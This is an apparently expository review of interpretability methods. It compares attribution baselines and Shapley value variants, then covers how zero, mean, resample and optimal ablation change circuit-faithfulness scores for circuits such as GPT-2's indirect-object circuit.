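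Compared with this target, a mean-input baseline can give the wrong total, because a nonlinear model's output for the average input generally differs from its average output. Expected gradients gives the right total if the model's average prediction equals $f_0$, but it can still divide that total among the features differently from the target.

The paper's synthetic example shows both effects. The model is $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is 2, but its output for the mean input $(0, 0)$ is only 1. Applying the paper's formulas to that same input gives:

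| Reference | Average output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected gradients | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Canonical | 2 | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

When the mean input is its own baseline, there is no difference in output to attribute. Expected gradients attributes the whole shortfall of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_2$ is at its average. The canonical method attributes part of it to $x_2$, because inputs with an output of 2 have an average $x_2$ of 0.44.

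The second row is wrong only if the canonical comparison is the right one. Expected gradients correctly measures how the input differs from a randomly drawn one, which is a different comparison. The canonical method does have a practical advantage here. Its baselines are more alike, so expected gradients would need about 3.8 times as many random baselines for the same precision.

The differences were smaller on real data. Hentschel trained a network to 98.1% accuracy on small images of handwritten digits and ranked the pixels by their average importance over 540 test images. The canonical ranking correlated at 0.989 with expected gradients and 0.990 with a mean-image baseline, but only 0.754 with a black baseline. The methods agreed less on individual images. Expected gradients picked the same most important pixel as the canonical method in about 55% of images, and the mean image did so in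 59%. By this measure, the mean image was no worse a substitute than expected gradients, although its attributions can add up to the wrong total.

The digits also expose a weakness in the idea of a neutral input. A neutral image should get a probability of about 10% for each digit, but this network was confident about nearly every image. Its average loss on the test images implies that it gave the correct digit a probability of 10% or less on fewer than 3% of them. Yet the canonical weights were spread over the equivalent of 341 of the 1,257 training images. The weighted average of those images was neutral, but most of them probably were not.

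For house sales in Ames, Iowa, the neutral prediction was a log price of 12.014. The model's prediction averaged 12.002 over the baselines in expected gradients and was 11.948 for the mean house, so the totals were off by about 1% and 7% of the price. Expected gradients had an error because the model's average prediction wasn't exactly neutral. Overall feature rankings were again nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.996 between the canonical method and expected gradients. However, the most important feature changed with the baseline for 17% to 20% of houses. The canonical method explained 1,000 predictions in 1.5 seconds, compared with 18.7 seconds for expected gradients, because it needed only 123 baselines instead of 1,000.

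### Competing definitions of neutral

A rejected loan applicant probably wants to know what separates them from people who were approved. For Merrick and Taly's rejected applicant, the attributions explain a gap of 0.14 in the default score when the reference is neutral and 0.23 when it consists of accepted applications. Applicants with an average score might also have been rejected, so the neutral comparison might not show what approval requires.

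Hentschel accepts that this applicant's question calls for accepted applications as the reference, but labels such questions "contextual" because they use extra information, and reserves "canonical" for the comparison with a neutral prediction. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) extends the idea to another attribution method and also allows a decision threshold as the neutral level. The neutral reference is a reasonable default when nobody has asked a more specific question, but it is canonical only for explaining how a prediction differs from a neutral one.

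The neutral prediction also depends on the dataset. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. The neutral risk is then 1%, but it would be 50% in a dataset built with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If a patient's predicted risk is 10%, the attributions explain an increase from the 1% reference but a decrease from the 50% reference.

*FRInGe*, a method from May 2026, instead defines its reference as the prediction that gives every class the same probability, whatever the classes' frequencies. For the disease, that would be 50% in either dataset. The method changes the photograph in small steps that move the network's prediction towards equal probabilities, and collects gradients along the way, so nobody has to specify a baseline image in advance.

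The image at the end of this path is still a baseline, and completeness holds relative to it even if the network doesn't assign equal probabilities to every class there. Changing a photograph until the network becomes uncertain could also produce an image like the doctored microscope from the previous section, which looked unchanged to people. *FRInGe* penalises fine-grained changes to the image, which should reduce this risk. Across six image classifiers, its clearest improvement was on the Magnitude Aligned Scoring benchmark, while its results on tests that alter pixels were only competitive. The paper allows other references for other questions, such as a tie between two classes.

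Researchers can also change the model to suit the baseline. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) uses a blank molecule as its baseline. To make the network give it a neutral score of 0.5, the researchers filled two thirds of each training batch with blank molecules, half labelled positive and half negative. This training makes the blank input neutral, though it still isn't a real molecule.

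### Shapley values and missing features

Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members, raise the question of the reference distribution in another form. To explain a prediction, one reveals the features to the model one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when the model knows only the features in the set $S$, and there are $n$ features in total, then feature $i$ gets

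$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi + i) - v(B_\pi)\Big)$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders, $B_\pi$ is the set of features revealed before feature $i$, and $B_\pi + i$ is that set with feature $i$ added.

The difficulty is that most models can't run with features missing, so something has to fill the gaps. The interventional approach fills them with values from the dataset, regardless of what the known features are. The conditional approach uses only values that occur together with the known ones:

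$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Here $\bar S$ stands for the missing features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines one version with a single baseline and another that averages over random baselines. When the baselines are drawn from the dataset, the second version is the interventional approach, so it corresponds to expected gradients.

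Take a model $f = x_1$ that ignores $x_2$, in a dataset where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both have mean 0. For the input $(1, 1)$, the outputs are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The approaches differ when only $x_2$ is known. The interventional approach replaces $x_1$ with its average of 0, while the conditional approach sets $x_1$ to 1, the only value possible given $x_2$. With interventional values, $x_1$ raises the output by 1 in either order and $x_2$ never changes it, so the scores are $(1, 0)$. With conditional values, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

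*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example to argue for the interventional approach. It distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, $x_1$ and $x_2$ may always occur together, but a user can enter any combination into the model. If the goal is to explain what the model does with its inputs, changing one input should leave the others unchanged, and an input that the model ignores should receive no attribution.

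SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, already used the same calculation, but as an approximation. Its creators defined the values using conditional distributions, which are hard to estimate, so they approximated them by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional definition mistaken and think the values should be defined by the approximation instead.

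In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead keep the conditional definition and develop better estimates of the conditional values. They warn that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) add that filling in features independently creates combinations that never occur, and that a network's output on them may be meaningless.

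One test used generated data with 20 features that normally agree with one another, plus outliers in which the first five features disagree with the rest. The trained detector found every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Interventional explanations failed to do this in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with the most noise, while conditional explanations failed far less often. Interventional explanations mix features from different examples, which breaks the correlations that the detector relies on and creates new outliers.

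Hentschel acknowledges that combining a person's features with those of a neutral example can still produce unrealistic inputs, and treats the choice between interventional and conditional values as a separate issue.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that interventional and conditional values suit different purposes. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit among features that carry the same information. The two approaches agree when features are independent.

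Loan decisions are the best argument for attributions that are true to the model. Applicants want to know which changes would alter the decision, and changing a feature the model ignores won't help. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on Lending Club data and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. This reduced the predicted risk of default much more when the features were ranked by interventional attributions than by conditional ones.

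This result was almost guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when one substitutes the average for its value. Janzing and colleagues' experiments with linear models are circular in the same way, since they use this formula as the correct answer. The argument about the applicant doesn't depend on the experiment, but it assumes that people can change one feature without changing others.

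The best case for being true to the data comes from biology, where researchers want to learn about genes rather than a particular model. Chen and colleagues used gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

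Using interventional values with a model that itself spreads its weights over correlated genes gave a similar improvement. That model took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

Conditional values can also help find hidden discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to rely less on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, yet its interventional score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. An auditor who looked only at the interventional score could conclude that the bias was gone, even though the network was using other features as proxies for sex.

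The interventional score still correctly showed which inputs the network used. A conditional score can't distinguish a network that uses sex from one that uses a perfect substitute, as the 0.5 for $x_2$ shows. It can also depend on which unused features the researcher includes. Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation of a mortality model that didn't use it, and body mass index received credit while the importance of the other features fell. An auditor would benefit from computing both kinds of score.

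*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses knowledge of how features affect one another. In the example with $f = x_1$, suppose that $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 then changes $x_1$ as well, and the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ instead, setting $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$, and the scores are $(1, 0)$. A loan applicant could use these scores to see what a real change would achieve, but computing them requires knowing the direction of cause and effect, which can't be determined from the correlation alone.

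### A checklist for reporting attributions

With so many choices, explanations of the same prediction often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. It concludes that every method makes assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist so that studies publish theirs along with their heatmaps and rankings.

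The survey groups the assumptions into five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent, as in the dispute over Shapley values
- the reference
- the path from the reference to the input
- which altered inputs count as close to the original, for methods that test small changes
- what quantity a method passes back through the network's layers, for methods that work backwards from the output

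A checklist can help readers work out why two explanations disagree, though it can't settle which reference is right. Its entry for the reference has to be specific. "Averaged over background events" would describe two of the particle-physics rankings equally well, so the entry should also give the weights of the ten processes, which are the only thing that explains why the jet masses rank high in one and low in the other.

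## Ablation values and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

To compute Shapley values, researchers have to choose values to replace missing input features. They face the same problem when they remove a component inside a network, because later layers still need numbers in place of the component's output.

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. For every token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. The MLP processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from a running total called the residual stream and add their outputs to it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which each component is a node, with an edge to every later component that reads its output.

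A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure the share of the model's performance that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference dataset. Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, replaces it with the same component's activation on a different prompt. This is usually a corrupted prompt that has the same form as the original but lacks the information needed for the answer or points to a different answer.

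Imagine a head whose output is always 10 plus or minus 1. It is 11 when the right answer is the first name in a sentence and 9 when it is the second. A later layer subtracts 10, which leaves +1 as evidence for the first name or −1 as evidence for the second. If the right answer is the first name, the three ablations have these effects:

| Ablation | Head's output | After subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
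| None | 11 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 |
| Resample, from a prompt with the other answer | 9 | −1 |

Zero ablation removes both the constant and the signal, which gives the later layer a number ten times larger than any it gets in normal use. If performance then collapses, the cause could be the loss of the signal or the loss of the constant. Mean ablation removes only the signal. Resample ablation also keeps the constant, but it replaces the signal with another prompt's, which can push the model towards a wrong answer.

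The reference dataset determines what counts as constant. If this head's output were close to 0 on text without names, its mean over general web text would also be close to 0, so mean ablation would have almost the same effect as zero ablation.

Mean and resample ablation can give different results even after averaging over many resampled prompts. Suppose the head's output $h$ is 9 on half the prompts and 11 on the other half, and the later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 10)$. Mean ablation sets $h$ to 10, so the layer outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. Resampling gives 0 and 1 equally often, for an average of 0.5. The mean-input baseline and expected gradients differed for the same reason.

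### Finding the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

The measure of performance was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Logits are the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of prompts.

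The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to steer the last group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output.

Wang and colleagues found that ablating with zeros gave noisy results, so they used means instead. Their reference dataset consisted of corrupted prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The original prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. They also computed a separate mean for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

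If $M$ is the full model's logit for a name and $F$ is the logit after ablating everything outside the circuit, then the logit difference recovered is

$$\frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100\%$$

The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, at 3.10, so it recovered 87%.

### How the 87% moves

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that define an ablation method:

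| Choice | Options | Original indirect-object test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, mean, resample, random noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a run on the original prompt, or repair a run on the corrupted one | Damage |
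| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then repeated the indirect-object test with different methods.

The largest change came from ablating edges. The circuit's definition includes specific edges between heads, but the original test ablated only whole heads, so each remaining head could pass its output to every later head in the circuit, including along edges that aren't part of it. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, keeping the mean values and the specified token positions, the median recovery was well over 100%. The isolated circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the whole model did. This is worrying because the edge test is the closest match to the circuit's definition.

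Resample ablation gave lower recovery than mean ablation. The difference was statistically clear for node ablation but not for edge ablation. Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions the circuit specifies, also gave consistently lower scores.

Recovery rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to compute the means. The original test had used about seven per template. This is probably because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards specific wrong answers, while averaging over more prompts weakens those traces. Recovery was also higher when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary", than when it came second.

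The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. The 87% comes from averaging the logit differences over all prompts, then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both averages are 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The second gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real prompts, the second method gave substantially higher scores.

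Recovery also varied widely between prompts under a single method, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Some of these extremes probably come from dividing by a small number. If the full model barely prefers the right name, with a difference of 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 1 scores 10,000%. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

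The 87% score depends on the test as well as the circuit, though that doesn't make it wrong. Miller and colleagues point out that a different test might have led to a different circuit. Some other evidence for the circuit doesn't depend on replacement values. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also reasoned that a second mention of "Mary" should confuse a model that works by detecting repeated names. When they added a sentence that mentioned her again, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

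### A score of zero for the sports circuit

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One of them, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, performed much better in an edge test when they used mean values instead of resampled ones.

The other is a circuit that Neel Nanda and colleagues found in the language model Pythia 2.8B. Given a prompt such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", the model has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. The circuit's accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers switched from mean to resample ablation.

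Guessing would give 33%, and the fully ablated model scores roughly that under mean ablation. With resample ablation, the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. They carry a signal for a wrong answer, so the fully ablated model scores 0%, and so does the circuit. The circuit's 0% therefore means that it couldn't overcome a misleading signal, which is harder than answering when the signal is merely absent.

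It also doesn't refute the original finding, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not to find every component needed to produce the answer.

### The X-Proportion model

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model like GPT-2, so it is hard to say which test is most accurate. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a program into a network's weights, so that the purpose of every part is known.

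One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers with one head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. The MLP passes information about the characters to the head. The head also has an edge directly from the input, which it uses only for the position of each character. It needs the positions to average over just the characters so far.

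Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. The third character is in third position in every input, so resampling the edge from another input replaces the position information with an identical copy. The output doesn't change, so the edge isn't needed. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the edge has to stay. Position plays the same role here as the constant 10 in the earlier example.

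This difference affected an earlier test of automated circuit discovery. Arthur Conmy and colleagues checked whether three algorithms could recover the true circuits of two compiled models, X-Proportion and one that reverses a sequence. They defined the true circuits using zero ablation, so they included the position edge. But all three algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, under which that edge has no effect, and none fully recovered the circuits defined by zero ablation.

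Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuits using resample ablation, and all three algorithms then recovered them perfectly. They had also changed two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes, so the new definition may explain only part of their improvement. The third, ACDC, already removed edges one at a time, so its improvement is the clearest evidence that the mismatch caused the earlier errors.

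A benchmark can therefore give an algorithm a low score for a correct answer to a different question. The deletion tests for attribution maps had a similar problem with their replacement values.

### Whether a clear question settles the choice

One reader of this work replied that there is a correct kind of ablation once the question is clear enough. The reader recommended zero ablation for finding everything a model needs to produce a behaviour from scratch, and a mean or resampled value from prompts of a certain kind for finding what it needs when given a prompt of that kind. The researchers agreed and said this was what they had meant by "the ablation determines the task".

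For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all. They recommend mean ablation over similar prompts if the question is how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one. A circuit defined by edges also needs a test that ablates edges, and one defined at certain token positions needs a test at those positions.

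This is a good reply to the worry that faithfulness scores are arbitrary, but it still leaves some freedom in choosing the ablation method. Mean and resample ablation both suit the question about picking the right name, yet they gave different scores. Zero ablation also doesn't cleanly answer the question about producing a behaviour from scratch. In the example of the head, it produced a −10, which looks like overwhelming evidence for the wrong name, instead of leaving the later layer without information.

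The choice of corrupted prompts can also change what a circuit has to explain. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of corrupting an indirect-object prompt by swapping in a random name. The circuit then only has to explain why the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how the model identifies the indirect object. The benchmark fixes the corrupted version of every prompt so that different methods are tested on the same task.

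### Circuit papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent circuit papers usually state their replacement value, and several repeat their main results with a second one. Arora, Wu and colleagues do both in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits made of individual neurons, the separate numbers inside an MLP. The main task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are".

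They define running a circuit $C$ on an input $x$ as running the full model $M$ with every neuron $v$ outside the circuit fixed at its mean over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$C(x) = M\big(x;\; v = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}}[v(d)] \text{ for all } v \notin C\big)$$

If $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, averaged over the prompts, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, then

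$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ adjusts for the fully ablated model's performance, which the original indirect-object measure didn't do. Suppose a circuit answers 60% of the sports questions correctly and the full model answers all of them correctly. If we measure accuracy instead of the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.40 with mean ablation, where the fully ablated model scores 33%, and 0.60 with resampling, where it scores 0%.

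About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Arora and colleagues selected the neurons by attribution, which used its own baseline. For paired prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", the baseline was each neuron's activation on the other prompt, and when there were no pairs, it was zero.

In the second case, neurons are found using a baseline of zero but tested by fixing them at their mean. A neuron that is always at 10 can get a high attribution, even though fixing it at 10 changes nothing. They therefore repeated the test without pairs, this time using zero ablation. Neurons inside the MLPs still gave the smallest circuits, and the attribution method they preferred still beat integrated gradients. These comparisons between methods held under both kinds of ablation, but this doesn't show that any particular circuit's score would stay the same.

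In some studies the choice of ablation value has made little difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five models. They used zero for their main results, though they consider it arbitrary, and then repeated the experiments with means. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two ablations correlated at 0.97. Both versions supported their conclusion that ablating one task's circuit harms other tasks about as much. For circuits of neurons the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86 in their main settings, and the conclusions still held. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines heads that let a model learn a form of addition in which every answer is one too high. Zero, mean and prompt-specific replacements all reduced the model's accuracy on this task to 0% and restored ordinary addition to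 100%.

Other results do depend on the ablation value. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of finding these backups. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone had an AUC of 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. The paper's own method, which accounts for the backups' dependence on other heads, had an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 under four kinds of replacement. A method better suited to finding backups may be less sensitive to the ablation value, although this evidence comes from one task in one small model.

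Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varied the ablation value to check whether a small effect was real. They extracted circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, using rare tokens for some circuits and common ones for others. The circuits had different edges, which could mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently. With resample ablation, the edges found only for one group of tokens helped that group more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. With zero ablation, the advantage was at most 1.2 points and changed sign in two of the five models. Zero ablation had reduced the larger models to near chance, so a difference would have been hard to detect. But mean ablation kept the models working better, and the advantage wasn't statistically significant there either. They concluded that the advantage probably came from resampling.

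They also found that preserving all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, could raise the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. As with the indirect-object circuit, testing whole components includes connections that the circuit's definition leaves out.

Researchers still disagree about the best default ablation value. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges and replaces each removed edge's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt. It avoids zeroing because that makes it hard to tell whether an edge mattered or the model was simply in an unfamiliar state. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean activations instead. In early results, a stricter test that draws replacements from the full range of training text was much harder to satisfy.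 Another option, optimal ablation, uses the constant that reduces performance the least.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026) keeps a set of heads fixed and measures how their combined effect changes when they are removed or patched in either of two directions. It reports this sensitivity as a result and doesn't assume that a single circuit exists independently of the ablation.

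## Choosing the replacement value: optimal ablation and an induction feature

Optimal ablation tries to define the replacement value by a rule instead of by convention. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) start by asking how well a model could have done on a task without a given component. An ablation estimates this from how much the model's loss, a measure of error, rises after the replacement. Li and Janson argue that the loss can rise for two reasons, only one of which reflects the component's importance.

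### Deletion and spoofing

Deletion means the model loses the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing means the replacement value inserts misleading information, so the model may treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

The earlier head outputs 11 or 9 depending on which name is right. Every replacement value removes that distinction. Replacing the output with its mean, 10, has no other effect, but replacing 11 with 9, or either value with 0, also causes spoofing.

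Spoofing can account for most of the damage. Suppose a model has two equally common inputs and gives the right label a probability of 99% on each, and one component carries all the information that tells them apart. A model without this information would give each label 50%. Li and Janson measure loss by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. The 50:50 prediction has a KL divergence of 0.64 from the full model's. If the component's value comes from the other input, the model gives the wrong label 99% and the divergence is 4.50. Resampling takes the value from each input half the time, so its average loss is 2.25, of which deletion explains only 0.64.

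### The least harmful constant

To keep spoofing to a minimum, optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage. Let $M(x)$ be the full model's output, $M_a(x)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, $D$ the distribution of inputs for the task and $L$ the loss. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L(M_a(x), M(x))\right]$$

There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

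They prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average. Suppose a method draws the replacement $A$ at random, independently of the input. Its expected loss is the average of $g(A)$ over the possible draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge g(a^*)$$

Zero ablation and mean ablation are special cases in which $A$ is constant, and resampling from a random prompt is another special case. All these methods remove all the information the component carried about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above $g(a^*)$ to spoofing.

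The proof doesn't cover replacements that depend on the input. One example is counterfactual ablation, which uses the component's activation on a corrupted copy of the same prompt. Another is the separate mean that Wang and colleagues computed for each sentence template.

The mean is the optimal constant if the rest of the model is linear in the component and the loss is squared error. Otherwise the optimal constant can differ from the mean. In the earlier example where the later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 10)$, fixing $h$ at its mean of 10 gives an average squared error of 0.5. Fixing it at 10.5 reduces the error to 0.25.

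### Results in GPT-2

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs one at a time on the indirect-object task. The third column of the table is the median, over these components, of the optimal-ablation loss divided by each method's loss.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
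| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation provably gives a lower loss than the first three methods, so the finding is how much lower the loss is. For the median component, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the mean-ablation loss and nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation loss.

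The last column compares each method with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods. This method takes replacement activations from a corrupted prompt that shares most of its words with the original, so they seldom conflict with the rest of the model. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components is the closest to counterfactual ablation's. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the ranking correct, because counterfactual ablation is itself a choice of baseline. The two methods also disagree about the size of some effects. Their losses are close for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high under counterfactual ablation.

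Optimal ablation has the practical advantage of needing no corrupted prompts. Such prompts are easy to write when swapping a name is enough, but adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the activations no longer line up with those from the original prompt.

Li and Janson also used optimal constants to search for circuits, fitting the constants and choosing the edges at the same time. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the resulting circuits had 32% lower loss than circuits found and tested with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling.

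The hand-built indirect-object circuit also looked better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Li and Janson suggest that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it is. Alternatively, constants fitted to a circuit may make up for some of its faults.

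In a separate experiment, they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They removed the subject from the prompt, restored the original activations a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer returned. When the subject was removed by adding random noise, as in an earlier method, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. When it was replaced with an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while five-layer windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The choice of replacement therefore affects how localised the model's recall appears to be.

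### What remains arbitrary

The replacement value in optimal ablation depends on the task distribution and loss the researcher chooses. In the ReLU example, if the head's output is 11 on 80% of prompts instead of half, the best constant under squared error moves from 10.5 to 10.8. Under absolute error, the best constant is 11, which makes the model treat every prompt as one where the first name is right.

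The task distribution also determines which components can have nonzero importance. A head with the same output on every indirect-object prompt gets an importance of zero, because a constant can replace it perfectly. GPT-2 might still need that head to produce a name instead of some other word. A researcher could detect this by adding other kinds of text to the distribution, but that would change the task.

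Li and Janson measure the ablated model's loss against the full model's predictions, not the correct answers. Components that add noise, changing individual predictions but not average performance, therefore count as important, although they would count as unimportant if the loss were measured against the correct answers.

Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain even with the optimal constant. Suppose a later layer treats any value above 10 as evidence for the first name and any other value as evidence for the second. Then no constant is neutral, because each one counts as evidence for one of the names.

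A low loss also doesn't prove that a circuit is the one the model normally uses. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, but doubt that a model would have many of these for a complex task. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from February 2026, gives reason for more caution. Its author searched small language models for circuits that predict "he" or "she" after a name, and about 10 nodes were enough. The author then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of these nonsensical answers right.

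These circuits used zero ablation, which the author had preferred over mean ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, the author thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. The experiment didn't include optimal ablation, but that method adds fitted constants to the search, so the same concern about faithfulness applies.

A circuit can also depend on the replacement value used to find it. Senthil Kumar tested circuits for completing code documentation, using mean activations as the replacement instead of activations from corrupted prompts. Accuracy fell to zero for circuits in two models, though a circuit in a third still scored 0.92.

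### Later tests of optimal ablation

Mueller and colleagues included optimal ablation in their 2025 benchmark. They measured how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so a perfect score is 0. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, circuits found with optimal ablation scored 0.30, about the same as the 0.29 for mean ablation and much worse than the 0.03 for counterfactual ablation.

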